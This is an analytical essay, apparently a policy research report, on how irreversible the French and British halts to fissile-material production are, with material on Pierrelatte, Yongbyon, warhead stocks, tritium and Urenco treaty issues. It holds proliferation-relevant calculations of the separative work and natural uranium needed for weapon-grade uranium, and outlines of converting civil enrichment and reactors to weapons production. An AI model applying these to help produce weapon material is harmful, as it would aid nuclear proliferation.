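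American diplomats saw the opening of Pierrelatte to visitors as publicity. In an embassy cable released by WikiLeaks (2010), they described a French campaign to claim leadership on disarmament after President Obama's Prague speech of April 2009, and noted that *Le Figaro* had reported on the opened plant just before Obama visited Moscow. The campaign may explain the timing of the press tour, but it can't explain the invitation, which Sarkozy had issued a year before the Prague speech.

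Press articles on the initiative were mixed, although Volant and Garnier write that the press praised it. Kanazaki called France's efforts praiseworthy but thought a country that kept its weapons would win little support. The Irish Times cited sceptics who said that France had cut back because it already had more than enough material.

Sarkozy had asked the other nuclear powers to reciprocate, but France says none has. In February 2020, France again invited CD members to visit and told them that no other country had irreversibly dismantled such plants, according to UN Geneva (2020). The CEA also describes the visits, on an exhibition panel, as unprecedented for a nuclear-weapon state.

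That claim is fair if it means inviting foreign diplomats to see a whole production complex being dismantled. Other states have opened individual plants in other ways. In 2009, the United States began public tours of the B Reactor at Hanford, which made plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Britain put Calder Hall under Euratom safeguards after its own halt, which gave diplomats no tour but let Euratom's inspectors check the nuclear material there.

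## When does a shutdown become irreversible?

France calls the dismantling of Pierrelatte and Marcoule irreversible. Mayhew and Sokov's *Understanding the Principle of Irreversibility* traces the term to arms control between the United States and Russia. Earlier treaties had counted missiles and bombers but let each side keep the warheads it removed from them. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to set up a working group on making the cuts transparent and irreversible, partly to keep material from retired warheads out of new ones.

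In 2000 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) adopted 13 practical steps towards disarmament. The fifth applies "the principle of irreversibility" to nuclear disarmament and related arms control but does not define it. In 2010 they promised to apply irreversibility, verifiability and transparency in carrying out their treaty obligations, again without defining irreversibility. Governments have used the word for very different things. The Bush administration demanded the "complete, verifiable and irreversible dismantlement" of North Korea's nuclear programmes, while Kim Jong Un declared in 2022 that his country's status as a nuclear power was irreversible.

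After the 2010 conference, Switzerland commissioned two studies of the question, both published in 2011. Interest grew again in the early 2020s, when Britain and Norway paid for new research, and diplomats and experts held four meetings on the subject at Wilton Park in England between 2022 and 2025. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, a product of that research, acknowledges a suspicion that Britain was studying disarmament to appear active while keeping its weapons. He calls the criticism valid but thinks the work is still useful.

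### Four ways to measure irreversibility

One of the Swiss-funded studies, *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), came from VERTIC, a London research centre on treaty verification. It proposes measuring irreversibility by how costly and difficult rearming would be, on a scale with five levels for a country that has given up its weapons. It rejects the dictionary meaning because a state with enough money and determination can always rearm.

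| Level | What the country has done, in addition to the levels above |
|---|---|
| 1 | Dismantled all warheads and stopped making fissile material for weapons |
| 2 | Destroyed the pits, which are the fissile cores of the warheads |
| 3 | Destroyed its highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium, and opened all nuclear plants to monitoring |
| 4 | Eliminated all enrichment and reprocessing plants, including civil ones |
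| 5 | Eliminated all other nuclear plants, including power reactors |

France has not reached level 1, because it still has warheads, but it has already done part of what level 4 requires. Cliff and colleagues allow for steps taken out of order. They also point out that closing production plants has little effect in a country that already has enough material, as France does.

One argument for closing the plants early is that it would make rearming harder after a country had given up its last warhead. If the country kept its plants until then and a new government changed its mind a year later, most of what it needed would still be in place, because one year is too short to dismantle an enrichment plant or dispose of a large stock of plutonium. If the country had instead dismantled its plants decades before and run down its stocks along with its warheads, the new government would have to start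 almost from nothing. On this view, the demolition of Pierrelatte does little to constrain France today but could matter a great deal if France ever disarmed.

In 2024, O'Sullivan proposed a narrower test for a single plant. Under this test, a shutdown is irreversible once the operators have removed or destroyed the essential equipment, so that anyone who wanted to use the plant again would have to rebuild it. The IAEA makes a similar distinction for civil plants. It considers a plant closed down when operations have stopped and the nuclear material has been removed. Inspectors still need to watch the plant at this stage because the operators could bring material back. The IAEA considers the plant decommissioned only when its essential equipment has been removed or no longer works, and routine safeguards there can then end.

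This test is the easiest to apply, since an inspector can compare a building with a list. It also allows France to call G2 irreversibly shut down with 1,200 tonnes of graphite still inside. But it covers only one plant at a time, so a state could pass it at one plant and make the same material at another.

Ritchie gives the broadest account. He starts from studies of how large technical systems grow and decline, and describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. The network lasts only if people fund it, train recruits, write manuals, replace worn machinery and persuade politicians that it is worth the money. Disarmament becomes hard to reverse when the links between the network's parts break and the parts themselves begin to disappear.

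The decline of a technology can be described as weak or strong. In weak decline, a country stops using the technology but keeps everything it would need to resume. In strong decline, the equipment is gone, the people who understood it have retired or died, and the law may forbid the technology. Pierrelatte falls between the two. Its machines have been scrapped, but some of its operators moved to the civil plant next door, and its owner, the CEA, still designs warheads.

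With this approach, it is hard to know where the network ends. Ritchie notes that Britain's military and civil nuclear industries are closely linked, so greater irreversibility requires giving up more of the civil industry. Inspectors could not check most of the measures at the far end of his scale. These include limits on power reactors, which conflict with the right to peaceful nuclear energy in the NPT, and even a general decline in militarism.

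*The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, approaches the question from the negotiators' side. Using VERTIC's levels, it weighs how confident other countries could be that a step would last against whether the step is politically, legally and technically feasible. The measures that give the most confidence also tend to need the most intrusive inspections and the most money.

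A technically sound method of disposing of old weapon material can still fail because the other side does not trust it. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium into reactor fuel for American power stations. Once the stations had used the fuel, nobody could dispute that the weapon material was gone. In 2000 Russia and the United States agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium each, but plutonium cannot be diluted with another isotope in the same way, and the Americans later wanted to mix theirs with a secret additive and bury it. The two sides argued over whether the methods were irreversible, and they had not settled the argument when the agreement was suspended in 2016, as Mayhew and Sokov recount.

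By this measure the French demolition was highly feasible, because France did not have to negotiate with anyone, but outsiders had to take much of it on trust. Cliff and colleagues warn against equating verification with irreversibility, and the French case supports them. A working plant can be restarted even if a camera can detect the restart. Pierrelatte's crushed barriers cannot be used to enrich uranium again, whether or not an inspector saw them.

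### Is irreversibility a fiction?

Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, told a Wilton Park meeting that the idea of irreversible nuclear disarmament was misconceived. In *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* (Ford 2024), the revised text of his remarks, he calls irreversibility in the strong sense "simply a fiction". He argues that if a country could build nuclear weapons from scratch once, it can do so again, and more easily, because everyone now knows it is possible and many people know roughly how. He says the time, cost and difficulty of rearming are matters of degree, which the word "irreversible" doesn't allow for.

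Other researchers mostly agree with him about the facts. Cliff and colleagues had written 13 years earlier that all disarmament actions are reversible, but they and most later researchers argue that irreversibility need not be perfect. A 2018 paper for an international partnership on disarmament verification distinguished "adequate" from "total" irreversibility, and Ritchie adopts the distinction. Mayhew and colleagues likewise look for sufficient irreversibility, with enough openness for others to detect rearmament in time.

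That gives a usable standard:

time needed to rearm > time needed to notice + time needed to respond

Raising the cost of reversing a shutdown helps because fewer governments will pay it. Making the work more visible helps others notice it sooner. Ford is right that "irreversible" is a poor name for this, and "hard to reverse" would be more accurate, but his objection doesn't invalidate the standard.

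Irreversibility is a demanding standard, and a halt to production does not meet it by itself. The years needed to build another Pierrelatte would matter only once France's existing stock of fissile material ran out.

Ford also questions whether irreversibility is desirable at all. After the Cold War, the United States kept a reserve of retired but not dismantled warheads. He argues that without this insurance, the country would have cut its deployed forces more slowly. He also suspects that the shrinking of American weapons factories encouraged Russia and China to build up their arsenals, since they knew the United States would struggle to keep pace. He offers no direct evidence for this, and both countries had other reasons to build up.

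Jonathan Schell made a related argument in the 1980s from the opposite political direction. He thought countries without nuclear weapons could still deter one another if each could quickly rebuild its arsenal. Ford doubts this would work, as did the US National Academy of Sciences, whose objections Cliff and colleagues summarise. In a crisis, each country might rush to rearm before the others, and the work of staying ready to rearm would make cheating easier to hide.

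Ford's point about insurance fits France rather well. If President Chirac had been required to give up the existing stock as well as the plants, he would almost certainly have kept Pierrelatte.

Ford's and Ritchie's views are closest on politics. Ford observes that Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear programmes after their military dictatorships fell, and that South Africa gave up its bombs as apartheid was ending. Ritchie also treats a state's intentions as half of the problem, with its capacity as the other half. Demolishing a plant affects only capacity, so it matters most when intentions change.

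### A ladder of shutdowns

These accounts can be combined into a series of stages toward the irreversible shutdown of a single plant. The first two stages leave the plant largely intact, and O'Sullivan's test corresponds to the fourth.

| State of the plant | What a restart would need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Staff, uranium or fuel, and an order | Yongbyon reactor in North Korea, 1994 |
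| Disabled | Repair or replacement of a few parts | Yongbyon, 2008 |
| Essential equipment removed but kept | Reinstallation and testing | Diffusers in storage at Pierrelatte, 2002 |
| Essential equipment destroyed | Manufacture of new equipment | Pierrelatte after workers crushed the barriers |
| Buildings and services gone | A complete new plant | Diffusion plant at Capenhurst |
| Skills and suppliers gone | A new plant, and people who can work out again how to make and run it | Gaseous diffusion, probably within a few decades |

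The time needed grows from weeks on the first rung to years on the fourth and fifth. Cliff and colleagues estimate that rearming would take perhaps a decade or more for a small country that had lost all its nuclear plants and its stock of HEU. It would take less time for a rich country with a large civil industry.

The steps toward an irreversible shutdown can happen out of order. A plant may lose its skilled staff while the machinery is still in place, or lose the machinery while the staff stay, as happened at Pierrelatte.

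The ladder also measures only one way back. A government that wants fissile material again does not care whether it comes from the old plant. It can repair that plant, build a new one or convert a civil one, and it will probably choose whichever is quickest or cheapest:

difficulty of reversal = the lowest of (repair, new plant, conversion)

Dismantling makes the first option harder but does not affect the other two. Cliff and colleagues make part of this point when they write that some forms of disablement effectively write off a plant, because building a new one would be easier than repairing the damage. After that, further demolition makes it hardly any harder to resume production. For example, removing G2's graphite core would be worth doing for safety, but it would hardly delay a French return to plutonium production, since building a new reactor is already the better choice.

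The possibility of converting civil plants is often the weak point in a shutdown. VERTIC describes a hypothetical "Country A" with 129 warheads, a military centrifuge plant and a civil one. If it closes the military plant, it can still make weapon-grade uranium in the civil one, because both kinds of enrichment use the same process and HEU only needs more of it. Enriching uranium to 4% U-235, a typical level for power-reactor fuel, takes about three-quarters of the separative work needed to reach 90%. This is why level 4 on VERTIC's scale includes civil plants, and why few countries with a nuclear industry would accept it.

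### Shutdowns that become final by themselves

A closed plant gets harder to restart even if nobody dismantles it. Seals dry out, metal corrodes, and electronic parts go out of production. Restarting Pierrelatte after ten years of neglect would have meant inspecting thousands of worn machines and replacing many of them.

Replacing equipment depends on suppliers, and suppliers of specialised parts disappear quickly. A factory that makes diffusion barriers has no customers once the diffusion plants have closed. It may still have the drawings, but someone would have to rebuild the production line and get it to work. Ordinary pumps and valves are much easier to replace because other industries buy them.

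Safety rules also make it harder to restart a closed plant. Regulators often let an old plant keep running under conditions they would not accept at a new one, and a long closure gives them a chance to ask for improvements. Pierrelatte's buildings fell short of newer earthquake standards before workers had finished emptying them. The N Reactor at Hanford had made plutonium for weapons since the 1960s. In January 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, the United States shut it down for safety improvements. The government at first intended only a pause, but the reactor never resumed production.

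The loss of skilled workers is slower and harder to see. Much of their knowledge is tacit, learned by doing the job and impossible to write down in full. Even with computer-controlled tools, making warhead parts takes experienced machinists. If a generation of them retires without training anyone, their replacements have to rediscover the craft. James Acton and George Perkovich, two disarmament scholars whom Cliff and colleagues quote, reason that a country's advantage in this knowledge might last about as long as its final generation of weapon workers.

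The United States began such a decline in the 1990s without deciding to. According to Ritchie, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons after the Soviet collapse, officers saw fewer reasons to specialise in them, and the laboratories lost experienced staff. Critics called this "structural disarmament". The government then took steps to reverse the decline, which suggests that a rich state can stop one if it acts while some of the experts are still working.

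Gradual decay is a less reliable barrier to restarting a plant than demolition, because foreign governments cannot easily tell how far it has gone, and a government in a hurry can pay for new parts or waive its own safety rules. Military plants often have a separate regulator anyway. But decay costs nothing and needs no decision, and for some old plants it has probably done more than the official halt to prevent a restart.

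### Yongbyon and its cooling tower

North Korea has tried the two most easily reversed kinds of shutdown at its small graphite reactor at Yongbyon. During the freeze that began in 1994, it kept the reactor shut down, and technicians sealed about 8,000 used fuel rods in canisters while IAEA inspectors watched. Cliff and colleagues credit the freeze with stopping the plutonium programme for almost a decade, but the reactor was running again within about two months of the freeze collapsing.

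The fuel rods were at least as important as the reactor. The freeze had left North Korea with both the rods, which already contained plutonium, and an intact reprocessing plant. In October 2003 the country announced that it had finished reprocessing the rods, and American experts who visited the following January found the canisters gone or empty.

The second attempt went further. In 2007 North Korea agreed to disable the reactor and related plants by removing or cutting selected parts. Cliff and colleagues note that these measures were meant to delay a restart by only about a year. In June 2008 North Korea also blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of foreign television crews, and the pictures were shown around the world as evidence that the reactor was finished.

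In April 2013 North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor, and by late summer satellite images showed steam coming from the site. North Korean engineers had arranged to cool the reactor with water from the nearby river instead of rebuilding the cooling tower.

The tower only got rid of waste heat at the end of the process, and a river can do that just as well. A checklist might well have counted the tower as essential equipment, because a reactor needs cooling. The parts missing at G2 include the heat exchangers and the large gas pipes that carried heat out of the core, which a river cannot replace. O'Sullivan's test works only if the inspector asks how easily the owner could replace the missing parts.

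The tower also shows that how visible a step is can mislead people about how hard it is to reverse. Its collapse was the most dramatic step in the whole process but one of the easiest to get around. Crushing Pierrelatte's barriers, which happened indoors, did far more to prevent a restart.

North Korea announced in 2009 that it was abandoning disablement, and it could probably have restarted the reactor much sooner than 2013 had it made this a priority. The five-year gap between 2008 and 2013 therefore does not show that the reactor was hard to restore, and the time a plant has been idle is generally a poor guide to how long a restart would take.

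### When a better technology arrives

North Korea had meanwhile developed another way to make material for a bomb. In October 2002 the United States accused it of running a secret enrichment programme, which it denied. In November 2010 North Korea showed visitors a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon. Negotiators had spent years on a reactor that everyone knew about, but even destroying it completely would not have stopped North Korea from enriching uranium.

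For a country that once used gaseous diffusion, centrifuges are a way back that avoids the old plant altogether. A single centrifuge separates isotopes so much better than a diffuser that a few dozen stages can do what took Pierrelatte 2,096. The saving in electricity is just as large. Diffusion uses roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours for each separative work unit (SWU), and modern centrifuges use about 50. For a plant of Pierrelatte's estimated capacity, 300,000 SWU a year, that gives:

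- diffusion: 300,000 × 2,400 = 720 million kilowatt-hours a year, or about 82 megawatts on average
- centrifuges: 300,000 × 50 = 15 million kilowatt-hours a year, or about 1.7 megawatts

A plant that draws 82 megawatts needs heavy power lines and gives off a lot of heat, both of which are hard to hide from satellites, while one that draws less than two megawatts can look like an ordinary factory. The new technology makes reversal less costly and harder to notice, so a shutdown is less likely to meet either part of the standard that researchers offer in reply to Ford.

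A country that had never built centrifuges would need years to learn how, but one that already makes or buys them for its power industry faces little of that difficulty. Losing the skills used in its old enrichment plants then does much less to make a shutdown irreversible, because it no longer needs them. France was already building a centrifuge plant next to Pierrelatte while workers were still crushing the old plant's diffusion barriers.

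## What can France and Britain still produce?

France can enrich far more uranium today than it could at Pierrelatte, even though it has demolished its military plants. Britain, which demolished no plants for the sake of disarmament, can no longer separate plutonium on an industrial scale. Both countries hold enough fissile material for several times as many warheads as they have, so neither would need to resume production to build more.

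| | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Fewer than 300 until the increase announced in 2026 | A ceiling of 260, set in 2021 |
| Plutonium for weapons | About 6 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |
| Highly enriched uranium (HEU) | About 25 tonnes | About 22 tonnes, including submarine fuel |
| Separated civil plutonium | More than 90 tonnes | About 140 tonnes, some of it foreign-owned |
| Civil enrichment | Georges Besse II, about 7.5 million SWU a year | Capenhurst, over 4 million SWU a year |
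| Reprocessing | La Hague, in operation | None since 2022 |
| Tritium | A programme at the Civaux power station | No reactor of its own since 2004 |

### France enlarges its arsenal

On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would increase its number of nuclear warheads. The limit of 300 had stood since President Sarkozy's Cherbourg speech in 2008. Hollande confirmed it in 2015 and Macron in 2020.

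The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, then explained to the regional newspaper *Le Dauphiné Libéré* where the material would come from. France had kept the uranium and plutonium from warheads it dismantled after the Cold War, she said, and this stock was "totalement suffisant" (fully sufficient) for the new ones. Estimates in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials to produce* support her:

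| | Plutonium | HEU |
|---|---|---|
| Available for weapons | 6 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| In 300 warheads | 1.2 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| Average per warhead | 4 kg | 17 kg |
| Left over | 4.8 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Extra warheads this could supply | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The two columns agree closely partly because the amounts per warhead are assumptions. The Panel notes that nobody outside the programme knows how much plutonium or HEU a French warhead contains. The HEU figure is higher than the 12 kg for a simple uranium bomb, probably because thermonuclear warheads often use HEU in their second stage as well.

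Doubling the French arsenal to 600 warheads would take about 10 tonnes of HEU, and France would have enough even if its stock were much smaller than estimated. The bottom of the published range, 19 tonnes, would be enough for about 1,140 warheads in total. Philippe and Glaser's much lower estimate of what Pierrelatte made, 14 tonnes, would be enough for 840 before subtracting what France used in tests and lost in processing. France could have used or lost up to 4 of those 14 tonnes and still have enough for 600 warheads.

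Vautrin mentioned only material from dismantled warheads, which is a smaller pool than the whole stock. Sarkozy said in 2008 that 300 warheads was half the Cold War maximum, so France has retired roughly 300, and the Panel concludes that it could at least double its arsenal. If Vautrin meant her words literally, the planned increase is probably less than a doubling. France has built new warheads since the 1990s, but each generation replaced an older one and freed its material, so the pool should be about as large as it was then.

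Workers have to purify, cast and machine old plutonium before it can go into new warheads, and in France they do this at Valduc, the CEA's warhead centre in Burgundy. In *Les cocottes de Valduc peuvent-elles fournir suffisamment de matières*, published in the strategy journal *Le Rubicon* in October, Cartier (2026) asks whether Valduc can supply enough material for the increase. The pace of the increase will also depend on how many missiles France has to carry the new warheads.

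Chirac halted production in 1996 because France already had more fissile material than it needed. That surplus remains thirty years later, so the halt did not prevent France from increasing its nuclear arsenal for the first time since the Cold War.

### Tritium from a power station

Vautrin made one exception, for tritium. She said it cannot be recycled in the same way, so the president had launched a national programme to secure the supply.

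France's last military source of tritium, the Célestin reactors, stopped in December 2009. Any tritium France held at that point had decayed to about 40% of its original amount by the time of Macron's announcement. That may have been tolerable while the arsenal was small and tritium could be recovered from retired warheads, but a larger arsenal needs more tritium while the stock is shrinking.

Warheads contain tiny amounts of tritium compared with plutonium. If each holds 4 grams, a figure often assumed for modern designs, 300 warheads hold 1.2 kg and lose about 66 grams a year to radioactive decay, while 400 lose about 88 grams. France keeps its figures secret, but the need grows in proportion to the number of warheads, whatever the amount in each.

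In March 2024 France announced a plan to make tritium at Civaux, a nuclear power station near Poitiers owned by the state company EDF. As in the Célestins reactors, lithium would be placed in the reactor. The reactor would keep producing electricity while it made tritium, so France would not need to build another military reactor.

Making tritium at Civaux does not breach the moratorium, because tritium is not fissile. But it brings a civil power station into the supply chain for warheads, as the United States had already done. *Militärische Interessen* (2026), an article on the German anti-nuclear campaign site umweltFAIRaendern, objects that uranium enriched for peaceful use could end up fuelling reactors that make tritium for weapons. The article raises this only as a possibility, without evidence that it has happened at Civaux. Still, a state that makes tritium in a power station will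 find it hard to keep its civil fuel entirely separate from its weapons programme.

### Could France make plutonium again?

France has separated far more plutonium for power stations than for bombs. Its civil stock is more than 90 tonnes, about fifteen times its military stock, and is under Euratom safeguards. The civil plutonium comes from used power-station fuel that Orano reprocesses at La Hague in Normandy. Orano turns some of this plutonium into fresh fuel.

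Most of this is reactor-grade plutonium, which would make a usable weapon but is a poor replacement for the plutonium France already has for weapons. It gives off more heat and more neutrons, so French designers would have to change their warheads, and France has carried out no nuclear tests since 1996 that could prove a new design. France has no reason to attempt this because it has 4.8 tonnes of better material to spare.

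To make new weapon-grade plutonium, France would have to remove fuel from a power reactor after a few months instead of the usual three or four years. Each fuel change requires shutting the reactor down and opening its pressure vessel, so EDF would lose a great deal of electricity. It would also use far more uranium. The fuel would then go to La Hague, which is licensed to reprocess 1,700 tonnes a year, compared with an average of about 480 tonnes a year at Marcoule's UP1 plant over its life.

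By dismantling Marcoule, France gave up reactors and a reprocessing plant built to make plutonium for weapons. It still has larger civil ones in working order that could do the same, though less conveniently. France could not do this discreetly, because Euratom inspectors track the fuel and the frequent shutdowns required would show up in public data on electricity output.

### How much could Georges Besse II enrich?

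For uranium, separative work allows a direct comparison between a civil plant and a military need. The calculation begins with the mass balance. To make 1 kg of uranium at 90% U-235 from natural uranium (0.711%), while leaving 0.3% in the waste, a plant needs

feed = (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218 kg

and discards about 217 kg. Each of these streams has a "value" that depends on its enrichment x:

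V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The separative work is the value of the product and the waste together, minus the value of the feed:

SWU = 1 × V(0.90) + 217 × V(0.003) − 218 × V(0.00711) ≈ 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 ≈ 193

(The result uses unrounded masses.) So producing 25 kg takes about 4,800 SWU and five and a half tonnes of natural uranium. This 25 kg is slightly less than the IAEA's significant quantity, which is measured by U-235 content alone.

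Georges Besse II, the centrifuge plant that replaced the civil diffusion plant next to Pierrelatte, has a capacity of about 7.5 million SWU a year, and Orano is expanding that by roughly a third. At its present capacity, the plant can supply 4,800 SWU in less than six hours, while the old military plant, at an estimated 300,000 SWU a year, would have taken about six days. In a year, Georges Besse II could in theory make 39 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, more than the whole French stock.

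Those figures measure capacity, and France would have to adapt a plant before using it to make HEU. A commercial centrifuge plant consists of many parallel cascades, each of which enriches natural uranium only to power-station level, around 5%. To reach 90%, engineers would have to connect cascades in series or feed the product through again several times. They would also need smaller vessels and containers, because a quantity of uranium that is safe at 5% can start a chain reaction at 90%.

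Even a much smaller increase in enrichment takes preparation. At Capenhurst in 2026, Urenco, which runs the British plant, enriched uranium to 7% for the first time. According to World Nuclear News' *Urenco's Capenhurst site produces LEU+ in first trial run*, the company first needed permission from the nuclear regulator, ran the trial for five days and still had to work out how to transport the product. Converting part of Georges Besse II to make HEU would probably take months, and Euratom inspectors would notice the changes to the pipework.

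France also faces a legal obstacle separate from its moratorium. The centrifuges at Georges Besse II come from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which is owned equally by Urenco and Orano and uses technology developed mainly at Urenco. France joined this arrangement through the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff with Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. As the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* explains, Article IV of the treaty bars plants built in France with this technology from producing weapon-grade uranium for nuclear weapons.

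France has made a binding promise to three other governments about this one plant, whereas Chirac's announcement was not binding. The clause does not forbid military uses other than weapons, and Georges Besse II already supplies the low-enriched uranium (LEU) in French submarine reactors. Nor would the clause apply to a centrifuge that France developed entirely by itself, but developing one would take years, and France has little reason to start when it has 20 tonnes of spare HEU.

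### What Britain has in store

Britain has published more about its military stocks than France. Its 1998 defence review put the military stock of plutonium at 7.6 tonnes. After the government moved 4.4 tonnes to safeguarded civil stocks, 3.2 tonnes remained for weapons. In 2006 the Ministry of Defence reported that it had held 21.86 tonnes of HEU for all defence purposes in March 2002. It did not say how this was divided between warheads and submarines, and the total has presumably changed since then as material arrived from the United States and reactors used some up.

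At 4 kg a warhead, 3.2 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for 800 warheads, about three times the ceiling of 260. If British warheads contain as much HEU as the Panel assumes for French ones, 260 of them would hold about 4.3 tonnes. So Britain could also build many more warheads without producing more fissile material, although it is harder to judge how much HEU it has to spare because the navy draws on the same stock.

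The civil plutonium at Sellafield, about 140 tonnes, is the largest such stock in the world. In January 2025 the British government decided to immobilise the British-owned part by turning it into a solid, stable form fit for burial. This will take decades, and afterwards the plutonium will be far harder to recover than it is now, stored as oxide in cans.

Britain could not easily replace any of this plutonium. The THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield closed in 2018, and the site's older reprocessing line, which had served the military, closed in 2022. Britain's remaining power reactors still produce plutonium in their fuel, but no British plant can now separate it in quantity. France could resume plutonium production more easily than Britain, despite the dismantling at Marcoule.

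### Why Britain wants to enrich for submarines

Britain still depends on the United States for military HEU under the Mutual Defence Agreement, last amended in 2024. One provision covers HEU for naval fuel. Another allows the United States to supply nuclear material for use in British atomic weapons. Since 1984, a third has allowed it to supply enriched uranium and enrichment services for military purposes in general. The British moratorium covers only production, so Britain could import HEU for warheads without breaking it.

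In November 2024 the Defence Secretary, John Healey, said Britain was exploring how to "re-establish a nuclear-fuel cycle for reactor fuel for defence purposes". He added that the project would respect the voluntary moratorium on fissile material for weapons, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom announced a plan to produce fissile materials for defense*. At the time, Britain had no plant that could make HEU for naval reactors.

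The government has not explained in detail why it wants one. The Panel thinks the plan is connected with doubts about American supply, which is plausible because no American plant can now produce HEU. The United States stopped making HEU for weapons in 1964 and for everything else in 1992, and then closed and dismantled its diffusion plants. Since the 1990s it has fuelled its navy with HEU that was no longer needed for weapons.

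In 2018 the United States began to consider building a new plant for military HEU, and it has since given BWXT a contract for a pilot plant. Urenco has a large plant in New Mexico, but the United States accepted separate treaty conditions to get the technology, and its government treats that plant as closed to military work. The American naval reserve is still very large, at 84.7 tonnes. If the United States thinks it needs new production even so, Britain has reason to wonder how long its ally will keep sharing its HEU.

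British demand for uranium may rise too. The navy plans up to 12 attack submarines of a new class designed with Australia, and Rolls-Royce is to build the reactors for the Australian boats as well. A reactor core must last 25 to 30 years, so a government ordering submarines now must consider its uranium supply well into the second half of the century.

An enrichment plant for this purpose could be very small. The navy's real requirement is secret, but if, as an illustration, it needed 100 kg of uranium a year enriched to 93%, the plant would have to supply 20,000 SWU a year, at about 200 SWU per kilogram. That is less than half a percent of the capacity of Urenco's civil plant at Capenhurst. At 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the centrifuges would draw an average of 114 kilowatts, about as much as a few hundred British homes.

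### The request to Urenco

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to support the plan. In August, *Deutscher Urananreicherer* (Wyputta 2026) reported that the company had confirmed to the Berlin newspaper *taz* that the request concerned its Capenhurst site. Britain made its weapon uranium there until 1962, and Nott wanted to put a separate military plant there twenty years later.

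Britain cannot treat Urenco as a British company. Germany, the Netherlands and Britain created it under the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to enrich uranium for civil customers. The British and Dutch states each own a third, and the German energy companies RWE and E.ON share the rest. The Bundestag's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company* (March 2026), a set of German government answers to questions from the Left party, lists Urenco's European plants at Gronau, Almelo and Capenhurst.

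The treaties leave Britain two possible routes, which the Panel works through article by article.

| | Use the existing Capenhurst plant | Build a separate military plant |
|---|---|---|
| HEU for submarines | Almelo allows it | Almelo allows it |
| HEU for warheads | Almelo forbids it | Neither treaty forbids it; only the moratorium stands in the way |
| Safeguards | Almelo requires them, but Britain could withdraw military material | The treaties require none |
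| Who could block it | The Dutch and German partners in Urenco | Any of the partners, through the company that makes the centrifuges |

The Treaty of Almelo forbids Urenco's joint enterprises to make weapon-grade uranium "for the manufacture of nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". Neither that wording nor Britain's 1995 announcement rules out making it for submarine reactors. The treaty also requires appropriate safeguards at all the consortium's plants. In Britain that now means the voluntary agreement with the IAEA, because the country left Euratom when it left the European Union. In the Panel's reading, Capenhurst must stay on the list of plants open to inspection, but Britain could legally withdraw military material made there from safeguards.

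Such a withdrawal would conflict with another British promise. In its 1998 defence review, the government said it would limit withdrawals from safeguards to small quantities of material unsuitable for explosives, and would publish the details. A batch of 93% uranium for a submarine core would not be a small quantity, and uranium enriched to that level can be used in explosives.

The partners might also refuse to allow military production inside a company founded for civil work. For both reasons, the Panel considers a separate plant more practical. The Treaty of Almelo reserves only the "commercial exploitation" of centrifuges for the consortium, and making fuel for Britain's own navy is not commercial. The treaty's restrictions on military use apply to the joint enterprises and to states without nuclear weapons, so they would not cover a plant owned by the British government. The Treaty of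 Cardiff restricts France but adds no limits on Britain.

France may not use ETC centrifuges to make weapon-grade uranium for warheads, but Britain could do so in a state-owned plant without breaching either treaty.

Britain would still have to obtain the centrifuges. The Treaty of Cardiff guarantees supplies to the partners, but the Panel thinks the guarantee would not cover a military plant. The committees that oversee the two treaties have no explicit power to refuse a partner, so a refusal would have to come from inside ETC, where the Dutch, German or French side could instruct its representatives to vote against a sale. This would formally be a company decision, and the votes might never become public.

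### The Dutch say yes and Germany buys in

The Dutch government responded on the day of Urenco's announcement. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, foreign minister Berendsen (2026) wrote that when Urenco was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence. He said Urenco was therefore obliged to cooperate, and that its involvement was compatible with international law. He added that the British plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies, and declined to comment further.

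It is unclear where this right is written down. Drimble's *Bijzonder besluit* (2026), a summary of a report in the Dutch newspaper *De Stentor*, mentions an exceptional clause in the Treaty of Almelo. The Panel went through the articles and describes no such clause. It finds that the treaty leaves the possibility open because its military restrictions do not apply to Britain, and says it does not know whether anyone recorded a reservation in 1970. The difference matters to the Dutch parliament because the Netherlands could vote against helping if the treaty merely permits British military use, but not if it imposes a duty to cooperate. According to a memo sent with the letter, further details could not be made public, and the government did not indicate that it would ask parliament for approval.

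France is very unlikely to object, in the Panel's view, since its own submarines already run on uranium from ETC centrifuges.

Germany took longer to reveal its position, and in July it had still made no public statement on the request. On 12 November, news emerged that the federal government wanted to buy RWE and E.ON's one-third stake in Urenco. Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026) gives the price as €4 billion, citing the newspaper *Welt*, and umweltFAIRaendern reports that the sum became known in the Bundestag's final budget session.

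Reports give different reasons for the purchase. *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund, 2026), citing government sources in *Handelsblatt*, says the aim is to secure European control over a company that is central to the British deterrent. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) suggests that Berlin also wants it for military purposes. The sellers, RWE and E.ON, have no use for an enrichment company now that Germany has closed its nuclear power stations, and insiders quoted by umweltFAIRaendern say the company's growing military work is another reason to sell.

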